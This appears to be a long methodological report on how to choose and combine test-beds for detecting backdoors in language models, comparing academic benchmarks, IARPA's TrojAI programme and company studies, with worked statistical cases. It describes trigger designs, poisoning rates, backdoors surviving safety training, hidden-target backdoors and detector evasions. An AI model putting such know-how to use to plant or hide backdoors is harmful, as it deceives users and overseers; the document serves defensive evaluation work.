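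ELBA-Bench is a long paper in the main proceedings of ACL 2025, the leading conference on computational linguistics. It shows that review at that level can miss contradictions between a paper's text and its results. Liu and colleagues write that one attack, GBTL, reaches about 95% accuracy on clean inputs and about 99% ASR on all data sets in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but their table gives it a clean accuracy of 54.75% on a text-message classification task. They also write that attacks based on fine-tuning consistently achieve high success rates, but in the same table and model, the BadNets attack succeeds 7.93% of the time on one classification task and 27.38% on another.

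A reviewer could have caught both errors by comparing a sentence with a table. The conference also published the paper with its miscounted models and repeated Vicuna figures. These errors don't make the attack toolbox useless, but a tester should work from the tables, not the summaries. ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system for ACL's conferences, now has a policy on "irresponsible" reviewers and, since May 2025, awards for great reviewers, so the organisers evidently know that review quality varies.

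ToxScreen has had the lightest review. ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, lists a 2026 paper called *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, whose abstract closely matches the project. The listing shows no track, but the ToxScreen team says in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that its paper will appear at ICML's workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. The listed paper is therefore almost certainly a workshop paper. Workshops usually review less strictly than the main conference, and NeurIPS lets authors submit work already presented at a workshop without formal proceedings.

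The project has also changed since the workshop version. According to the ICML abstract, no technique reliably surfaces backdoors. In their July 2026 preprint, Hughes and colleagues still warn that no method finds every backdoor, but add that a simple look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. The team's post describes a few hundred models and 12,000 random candidate strings, while the preprint describes roughly 800 models and 24,000. The workshop's reviewers probably did not see the collection that people can now download.

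### TrojAI's separate testers

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran TrojAI. IARPA's *TrojAI* fact sheet, last revised in November 2024, names ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International as the lead contractors for building detectors. It lists the testing partners separately: NIST, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories.

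TrojAI's main advantage over the academic collections is that different people planted the backdoors and built the detectors. The people planting backdoors had no detector to promote, and detector builders could not choose the test models. In contrast, BAIT's developers also assembled BAIT-ModelZoo, so they decided what a backdoor looks like as well as how to scan for it.

The testers were not fully independent, since IARPA paid both them and the detector teams, and its programme manager is the first author of the final report. Reese and colleagues explain that the detector teams wrote the chapters on their own methods, while the testing partners wrote the analysis of the detectors' performance. Where the two accounts of a method differ, the testers' analysis deserves more weight.

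It also matters whether a developer's TrojAI score comes from the official "test" leaderboard or the "dev" leaderboard. Both used the same hidden models, but the "dev" board waived some software requirements. Only "test" results counted for the programme, and they required a detector that could also retrain itself on new models. A "dev" score is still a blind result, but the detector behind it may not work outside the competition.

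NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* covers 28 data sets, from a trial round to a December 2024 round, and describes the test system and how to submit a detector. This is far more documentation than a conference requires. NIST dates one object-detection round to July 2022, but the final report's list of data sets gives August.

### Faults that the programme admitted

The January 2026 final report is unusually frank for one published by the work's funder. Reese and colleagues write that detectors easily overfitted to the training models or to the characteristics of a particular round, and that teams put a lot of effort into tuning for each round. Producing varied, high-quality test models also became harder as the models grew, they write. They call their exploration of sophisticated attacks on language models "only introductory" and list models above seven billion parameters among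 the gaps.

These admissions are credible because they do not make the programme look good, but some of the report's claims of success are less reliable. Reese and colleagues say in one passage that TrojAI overcame the problem of natural trojans, but a few pages later they list natural trojans, and the false alarms they cause, as an open research problem. The second statement fits better with the false alarms that persisted throughout the programme.

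The testers also exposed the weakness in their own April 2024 round. Four detectors had perfect scores, but not all of them worked well with less reliable triggers. Carnegie Mellon holds the copyright to this analysis, which suggests its institute did the work on models that NIST had trained. A programme with several testing partners can catch problems like this, whereas an academic team would need to find the time and money to retest its own benchmark.

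TrojAI did not certify any detector, so a supplier who describes a scanner as "NIST-tested" is reporting a competition result. The buyer should ask for the round, the leaderboard and the date. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated AI "red team", which attacks a system to find its weaknesses, or a certification body to test models before critical use.

### Upkeep after the programme

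TrojAI's last round was in December 2024. Its documentation was still online in July 2026, and NIST updated one of its catalogue records for the test models that September, so NIST appears to be maintaining the data. However, the documentation's front page has no named maintainer and no commitment to keep the files available. A maintenance plan, which is one of the responsible AI fields that NeurIPS now uses, would be useful here because the models are stored in Google Drive folders.

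The leaderboard's web page doesn't reliably show whether NIST still accepts entries. NIST's software rewrites the static page when the test computers produce new results, so the page could stay online for years after someone switched those computers off. A developer should ask NIST before spending weeks packaging a detector.

No named successor has taken over. Reese and colleagues say that other programmes at IARPA and at DARPA, the US military's research agency, "are looking to pick up where we are leaving off", but they don't name the programmes or say whether any will run a public test. An agency vetting a model today should not count on a government service to test it.

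### Companies and their own results

When a company tests its own detector, the public usually sees a paper and an announcement, and the company decides whether to share anything else. Microsoft introduced its scanner in February 2026 as a practical way to detect backdoored models at scale and "improve overall trust in AI systems". That goal is reasonable, but Microsoft also has a commercial interest in it because it sells AI services. In their abstract, Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the method recovers working triggers across "a broad range of models and fine-tuning methods". Someone who read only the announcement or the abstract could miss that the paper focuses on fixed triggers.

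The paper lists "ICML" as a keyword, but the keyword comes with the conference's standard template and does not show that ICML accepted the paper. Readers can check the conference's own listing to see whether it did.

Because Microsoft released the scanner, Sun and colleagues could show that it misses task triggers. They also found that it caught two of four models with ordinary trigger phrases, but this is weak evidence against Microsoft's figure of 88%. A scanner with a true detection rate of 88% would catch two or fewer out of four about 7% of the time, and Sun and colleagues planted their backdoors differently from Microsoft. They tested the scanner on new models, and replicating Microsoft's figure would require the original ones.

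Companies also choose which results to publish. If a team tries several scanners and writes up only the best one, the published score will be partly luck, just as it is when a team enters a competition 20 times. Conferences and TrojAI's organisers face the same problem to some extent, but TrojAI's leaderboard listed every result that a team submitted to a round, whereas outsiders have no such list of a company's internal experiments.

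Anthropic's sleeper agent results cast doubt on the kind of safety training that the company uses on its own products. Such a finding is easier to believe than one that promotes a company's product, although a company known for its safety work may also benefit from showing that the danger is real.

### What only a developer can test

Large developers can, however, build test models that academics can't. The ToxScreen team concedes in its post that the cheap fine-tuning used in current research is unrealistic, and that people are unlikely to deploy a model attacked this way. The team calls a backdoor "good" if the model keeps its abilities and otherwise behaves reasonably, because only such a model would pass the usual checks and be deployed.

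A developer can plant a backdoor early, put the model through its full safety training and see how much of the backdoor remains. Anthropic's backdoors persisted most in its largest models, so a company that tests a model far bigger than those in TrojAI or ToxScreen provides evidence that neither project can.

Outsiders then have to trust the company's account. A company could reduce the need for trust by copying TrojAI's structure, with one team planting the backdoors, another searching for them and an outside organisation holding the answers. Separating the teams also protects against insiders. Reese and colleagues mention a report that an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sabotaged the training of a model. If the same small group trains, tests and approves a model, one dishonest member could plant a backdoor and also influence the test meant to find it.

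### Can one kind of approval replace another?

| Question | Conference review | TrojAI | Company publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders get the test models? | NeurIPS requires data and usually code, but does not mention weights | Yes, after the round | If the company chooses |
| Did someone other than the builders examine the backdoors? | Reviewers read the authors' figures | Testing partners studied some of NIST's models | Usually only company staff |
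| Was the detector's score blind? | Depends on the authors' design | Yes, until the models were published | Usually not |
| Who chose the test models? | The authors | Testers with no detector in the contest | Usually the detector's developers |
| How large were the models? | Up to 70 billion parameters in ToxScreen and BackdoorLLM | Up to 9 billion | Potentially the company's largest |

Suppose a supplier advertises a perfect score on "a peer-reviewed benchmark". NeurIPS reviewers may have accepted the benchmark paper, but they did not review the supplier's test. The supplier could have tuned the scanner to the public models, reported the best of 20 versions or left out the models it missed. A hidden test like TrojAI's would address this gap.

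Keeping test models secret does not ensure that a test is well designed. Secrecy kept teams from inspecting TrojAI's April 2024 models, but testing only strong triggers still made unequal detectors look equal. The flaw became clear when the testers changed the mix of models, which an academic reviewer could also have suggested.

Researchers who are careful in one respect are probably, on average, careful in others, and an accepted paper is a safer starting point than an anonymous upload. But credentials are a poor way to choose between particular test-beds. BackdoorLLM appeared in the NeurIPS proceedings and won a prize, yet its main results lack the fine-tuned clean controls needed to measure a false positive rate. ToxScreen appeared only at a workshop, but it includes a matched clean control for every configuration, so it is the better choice for a tester who needs that rate.

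### Approval takes time

NeurIPS took 18 weeks from paper deadline to decision in 2025 and 20 weeks in 2026. The time from building a benchmark to publishing it can be much longer. BackdoorLLM dates from 2024, its paper appeared in the 2025 proceedings, and its main results still come from models from 2024 or earlier.

Government testing was slower still. Reese and colleagues say Meta's release of LLaMA in February 2023 made TrojAI's language-model work possible. The first language-model round came 14 months later, NIST published the test set 16 months after that, and the final report followed in January 2026. By then, the newest systems included reasoning models and agents, which TrojAI's tests did not cover.

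An old test-bed is still useful for rejecting detectors. The ToxScreen paper argues that a defence that fails on its simple backdoors will probably fail on more sophisticated ones. The exception is a detector built for other kinds of backdoor, such as those with topic triggers, because it may reasonably miss a fixed phrase. Passing an old test is much weaker evidence than failing one, particularly once the test models are public.

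Li and colleagues promise to keep adding new attacks and defences to BackdoorLLM, which keeps the benchmark relevant, but no NeurIPS reviewer has examined what they add after acceptance. A tester can use the reviewed version to compare a detector with published results, then run newer attacks as a separate test and report both scores.

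## Three worked choices

No published collection is best for every purpose, so a tester should start with the claim they want to test, rule out collections that cannot test it, and compare the rest.

### Conditions and trade-offs

A test-bed cannot support a claim if it has the wrong threat model, no clean models or no ground truth.

*STAR* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) is an extreme case of a mismatched threat model because it studies attacks that, like BadChain, work through the prompt. The model then has no clean counterpart, so a collection of labelled models can't test a detector for these attacks. The reverse mistake is to use a test on prompts to support a claim about models. Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard on data sets with up to 1,950 test questions, but on only three base models. Their false positive rate measures how often the detector misjudges an answer and is a poor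 guide to how often a scanner would reject a clean model.

A tester can often repair a lack of clean models by training some, but can't establish ground truth afterwards for a stranger's upload.

The other qualities (openness, breadth, number of models, secrecy, outside checking and recency) are matters of degree, and they often conflict. Publishing test models ends their secrecy, outside checks take time and so make a test-bed less recent, and covering more kinds of backdoor on the same budget leaves fewer models of each kind.

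A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the claim, including the detector's access, the kinds of backdoor and the highest acceptable false positive rate.
2. Discard every collection that fails one of the three conditions, unless the repair is cheap.
3. Set a minimum for each quality that the claim depends on, such as the number of clean models.
4. Combine collections until they meet the minimums, and train new models to fill the remaining gaps.
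5. Keep development models apart from confirmation models, fix the detector and its alarm level, and run the confirmation test once.

### Why a single total misleads

A tester might prefer to mark each quality, weight the marks and pick the collection with the highest total. The table does this for two collections, using rough judgements out of five. A researcher comparing methods might care most about openness, breadth and numbers, while an agency worried about detectors tuned to the test might care most about secrecy and outside checking.

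| Quality | Researcher's weight | Agency's weight | ToxScreen | TrojAI, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 25% | 10% | 5 | 4 |
| Breadth | 25% | 10% | 4 | 1 |
| Number of models | 20% | 10% | 5 | 2 |
| Secrecy | 5% | 30% | 0 | 3 |
| Outside checking | 5% | 30% | 1 | 5 |
| Recency | 20% | 10% | 5 | 2 |
| **Total, researcher** | | | 4.30 | 2.45 |
| **Total, agency** | | | 2.20 | 3.30 |

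Both sets of weights are reasonable, but they produce opposite rankings. High marks elsewhere can also offset a fatal fault in the total. TrojAI's round scores higher for the agency, but it would be little help if the supplier had started from a base model that the round doesn't include. Ranking the collections also obscures the option of using both.

### A published combination

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT, their scanner for fixed payloads, on 153 models from several sources. Twelve came from TrojAI's April 2024 round. They trained another 130 themselves, using an attack that needs two trigger phrases at once. Eight more covered four other published attacks, and the last three were closed OpenAI models that they poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. The TrojAI models gave them a test they had not designed, and training their own gave them a larger sample with more base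 models.

They also varied the training of their own models, with one to four passes through the data and poisoning rates from 1% to 10%. They left one Gemma model out of part of the test, explaining that the attack had not worked on it.

The average ROC-AUC of 0.98 is less informative. It covers 122 of the 153 models and averages eight groups equally, so a group of ten models counts as much as a group of 20. In one of the small groups, BAIT flagged one of five clean Mistral models, so its actual false positive rate there could be as high as 66%. Across all eight groups it flagged one of 61 clean models, which gives an upper bound of 7.5%. The four other attacks were each tested on one backdoored model and one clean one, which is enough to show that BAIT can catch such a backdoor but not how often it would.

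### Case A: a new weight scanner

The researcher wants to claim that the new scanner, given only the weights of a fine-tuned model, detects more backdoors than published scanners at a false positive rate of 5%. The claim should hold for attacks and base models that were not used to develop the scanner.

The SaTML contest has no clean models, and ELBA-Bench supplies tools instead of finished models. TrojAI's April 2024 round has too few clean models to measure a 5% false-positive rate, but the researcher can report results on that round separately for comparison with older papers.

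ToxScreen is the best choice for development, once the researcher removes backdoors that barely respond to their triggers. The researcher should hold out whole groups of similar models, because a random split would put near-copies on both sides, such as two models that differ only in where the trigger appears. The researcher could develop the scanner on the Llama and Qwen models with single-word and fixed-phrase triggers, then run the confirmation test on the OLMo and Gemma models, including those with Joe Biden and Gen-Z triggers, and on TrojAI's October 2024 test set.

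The researcher still needs to train some models. ToxScreen has no merged adapters and none of the heavily overtrained backdoors that Yan and colleagues found hard to detect. A few dozen OLMo and Gemma models could cover both gaps. Another 60 clean fine-tunes, each trained on different ordinary data, would supplement the roughly 68 clean models in the TrojAI set.

A test on 59 clean models can support a 5% limit on the false positive rate, but only if the scanner flags none of them. A scanner with an actual false positive rate of 1% would fail that test 45% of the time. With 124 clean models and up to two false alarms allowed, the test supports the same limit, and that scanner would fail only 13% of the time.

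The researcher should compare scanners by setting each one's alarm level on the development models, then counting the confirmation models on which they disagree. Suppose the new scanner catches 80 of 100 backdoored models and the best rival catches 70. If the new scanner alone caught 14 and the rival alone caught four, two equally good scanners would differ by at least this much about 3% of the time. If those counts were 25 and 15, the figure would be about 15%. The new scanner leads by ten models in both cases, but only the first is good evidence that it is better.

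Results like the first would justify writing, "With alarm levels fixed on Llama and Qwen models, the scanner caught 80 of 100 backdoored models in the confirmation test, against 70 for the best published scanner, and flagged two of 128 clean models." The researcher should also give the results for each base model and trigger type, because a scanner could reach this total while missing every model with a Gen-Z trigger.

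If the scanner needed the original base model, the researcher would have to give that model to every rival scanner able to use it. To make a claim about 70-billion-parameter models, the researcher would need confirmation models of that size, and the expense would probably limit the claim to fewer kinds of attack.

### Case B: a supplier's model

The agency has one model to judge, so it needs to know how a scanner behaves on models like the supplier's. It wants a scanner that flags at most 5% of clean models and catches most models backdoored with a fixed trigger phrase, when both kinds are fine-tuned from the same base model for similar work.

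No public collection is enough to establish this. ToxScreen is a close match only if the supplier started from one of its six base models, and vendors could have tuned their scanners on any published set. The agency can still use ToxScreen and the October 2024 round to reject weak scanners and draw up a shortlist.

A scanner can catch most backdoors and still be useless to the agency if it also flags clean models. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) reports a test of one scanner on 22 models during its development. The scanner labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious". An agency that rejected every model with either label would have rejected all 22. If it had acted only on the "backdoored" label, it would have had no false alarms among the 17 clean models, which is compatible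 with a true false-alarm rate of up to 16%. Even that limit may be optimistic, because these were development models. Tanveer presents the scanner as an aid to investigation, not as a way to approve clean models. The agency should decide before the test what it will do after each possible verdict.

For the main test, the agency or a laboratory that sells no scanners should download the supplier's base model and fine-tune 124 clean and 60 backdoored versions on data similar to the supplier's. It should keep these models secret, collect the shortlisted scanners as sealed software and run each scanner once, perhaps with TrojAI's published code.

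The clean models need varied training settings, because the agency may not know which settings the supplier used. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports no false alarms until the test included clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Two of the six clean models in that test scored 5% and 6% above the alarm level. Adjusting for the overall size of each model's weight changes removed both false alarms.

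The public base model could itself contain a backdoor, which all the agency's test models would inherit, including the supposedly clean ones. If a scanner that did well on other collections flags nearly all the test models, the agency should investigate the base model as well as the scanner.

Suppose the best scanner flags two of the 124 clean models and 48 of the 60 backdoored ones. Its actual false positive rate is then probably below 5%, and its detection rate probably above 70%. If the agency believes that one in 100 such suppliers would deliver a backdoored model, an alarm raises the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 33%. No alarm lowers it to about 0.2%, but this figure applies only to backdoors like the 60 in the test.

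If the scanner flags nothing, the agency can write: "The scanner raised no alarm on this version of the model. In a secret test on fine-tunes of the same base, it caught 48 of 60 backdoors with fixed trigger phrases and wrongly flagged two of 124 clean models." The agency can't write that the model has no backdoor, because the test did not include triggers based on topic or style. Reese and colleagues recommend combining tests with checks on a model's origin, filters on live traffic and continuous monitoring, which would give the agency some protection against backdoors that the scanner misses.

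After an alarm, the agency can't rely on cleaning the model. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal of a trojan an unsolved problem, since some of the weakness may remain. The agency would do better to ask the supplier to repeat the fine-tuning from the public base model under supervision.

If the supplier refuses to name its base model, the agency would have to build test models from several likely ones and accept a weaker conclusion. If the budget doesn't cover 124 clean models, the agency needs at least 59 for the 5% limit. Access to the supplier's training data would change the choice more, because the agency could also look for the poisoned examples.

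### Case C: hidden favour or hostility

The AI company wants to show that its audit can name a hidden target without being told who or what it is. Most public collections can't test this, because BackdoorLLM and TrojAI's language-model rounds use inserted words and phrases, and BAIT-ModelZoo was designed around a detector that looks for fixed payloads.

The nearest matches are the Elon Musk models from Hughes and colleagues and two models that Petrowitsch and colleagues released. One of the Petrowitsch models brought up whales on 79% of prompts about classical music and 2% of others. The other is hostile to Musk, and answered negatively on every new prompt about him and on 97% of prompts that called him only "the SpaceX founder", a description that was not in the training data. Both are useful for developing the audit, but Musk is now a familiar target, so finding him again would prove little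 about how well the audit works.

These models also show why a list of suspicious words is not enough. When Petrowitsch and colleagues searched the hostile model for its trigger, "Musk" ranked first, but the top ten also included Trump, Zuckerberg and Buffett. Their control confirmed that the list reflects who the training data discussed rather than who the model was trained to dislike. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a similar problem in the model triggered by an obsession with Harry Potter. Its scoring method ranked the one relevant text second out of 512, between a number and an arithmetic statement.

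The audit must therefore first produce a short list of names, then test how the model talks about each one. Hughes and colleagues used eight kinds of prompt for their Musk models, including direct questions, comparisons and prompts that touch on the person only indirectly. They counted only answers that discussed the person, so irrelevant answers didn't dilute the result. The company could apply the same method to every name on the list.

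For the confirmation test, a separate team should plant the backdoors. An outsider could draw 20 targets from a list of 1,000 people, organisations and topics, and keep the record of which were drawn. The team would train half the models to favour their targets and the other half to be hostile to them, since the public models cover only hostility. It should use a low poisoning rate, unlike Petrowitsch and colleagues' models, where poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. The models should then go through the company's normal safety training.

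The team also needs 20 controls. Some should learn neutral answers to the same prompts. Others should be benign fine-tunes that happen to change how the model discusses someone, such as a model trained on a newspaper archive with critical coverage of a politician. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that their own controls include no such models, and that their methods would probably flag them.

The company should report how often the true target is among the audit's five final names, and how often the audit accuses anyone in a control. Random guessing would include the target once in 200 attempts, so at least three successes in 20 would happen by luck less than once in 5,000 such tests. A small test can show that the audit sometimes works, but not how reliably. Three successes in 20 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 38%, and no accusations in 20 controls are compatible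 with a false accusation rate of up to 14%.

If the audit did well, the company could write: "In a blind test, the audit identified the hidden target in 12 of 20 models and reported no target in any of 20 controls. It found no target in the released model." Readers could see that the audit missed eight of the 20 targets, so finding none in the released model is weak reassurance.

The company would need a different test if it already had a list of likely targets, such as the candidates in an election. The audit would then only have to confirm or dismiss each name, and Hughes and colleagues' scoring would suit that task well. If the company suspected someone inside its own audit team, an outside organisation would have to run the whole test.

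### A one-page reporting template

The template below lists what readers need to judge a detector's score. The last column gives the entries for *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, which reports most of them.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and access | What the detector finds and what it needs | Names part of a trigger phrase from the weights; needs the base model and a few clean fine-tunes |
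| Test-bed version | Name, date, checksums and base models | Public notebooks retrain the models from fixed random seeds |
| Models excluded | How many, and why | One model that lost its backdoor; results for a base model that learned the task badly are kept separate |
| Tuning data | Models used to design the detector and set its alarm level; number of versions tried | 23 trigger designs for development, then eight new ones |
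| Backdoored models | Number of each kind; ASR with and without the trigger | 14 ordinary backdoors, from six trigger designs |
| Clean models | Number, training method and base models | Six in the test of varied learning rates; the alarm level for one base model rests on a single clean model |
| Error bounds | Upper and lower limits, counting related models as a group | Counts only: 14 of 14 allows a true rate as low as 81%, and no false alarms in six allows a rate as high as 39% |
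| Untested attacks | Triggers, payloads, entry points and sizes left out | Other payloads and poisoning rates; models above 0.5 billion parameters |
| Known evasions | Attacks that defeat the detector | Two, one of which trains the model against the detector's own formula |
| Who ran the test | Developer, colleague or outsider | The developer |

The method was fixed in writing before the eight new trigger designs were built, which is good practice for the researcher in Case A. The paper discloses that experiments on four of the eight later influenced which layers the method reads, so only the other four are new to the final version.

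The paper also avoids counting repeated evidence more than once. Under several attacks on one base model, the method missed the same two models, both with the trigger "Pelican dossier", so the paper treats those results as one finding instead of four. In the main result, if models that share a trigger design count once, the 14 successes become six, and the lowest plausible success rate falls from 81% to 61%.
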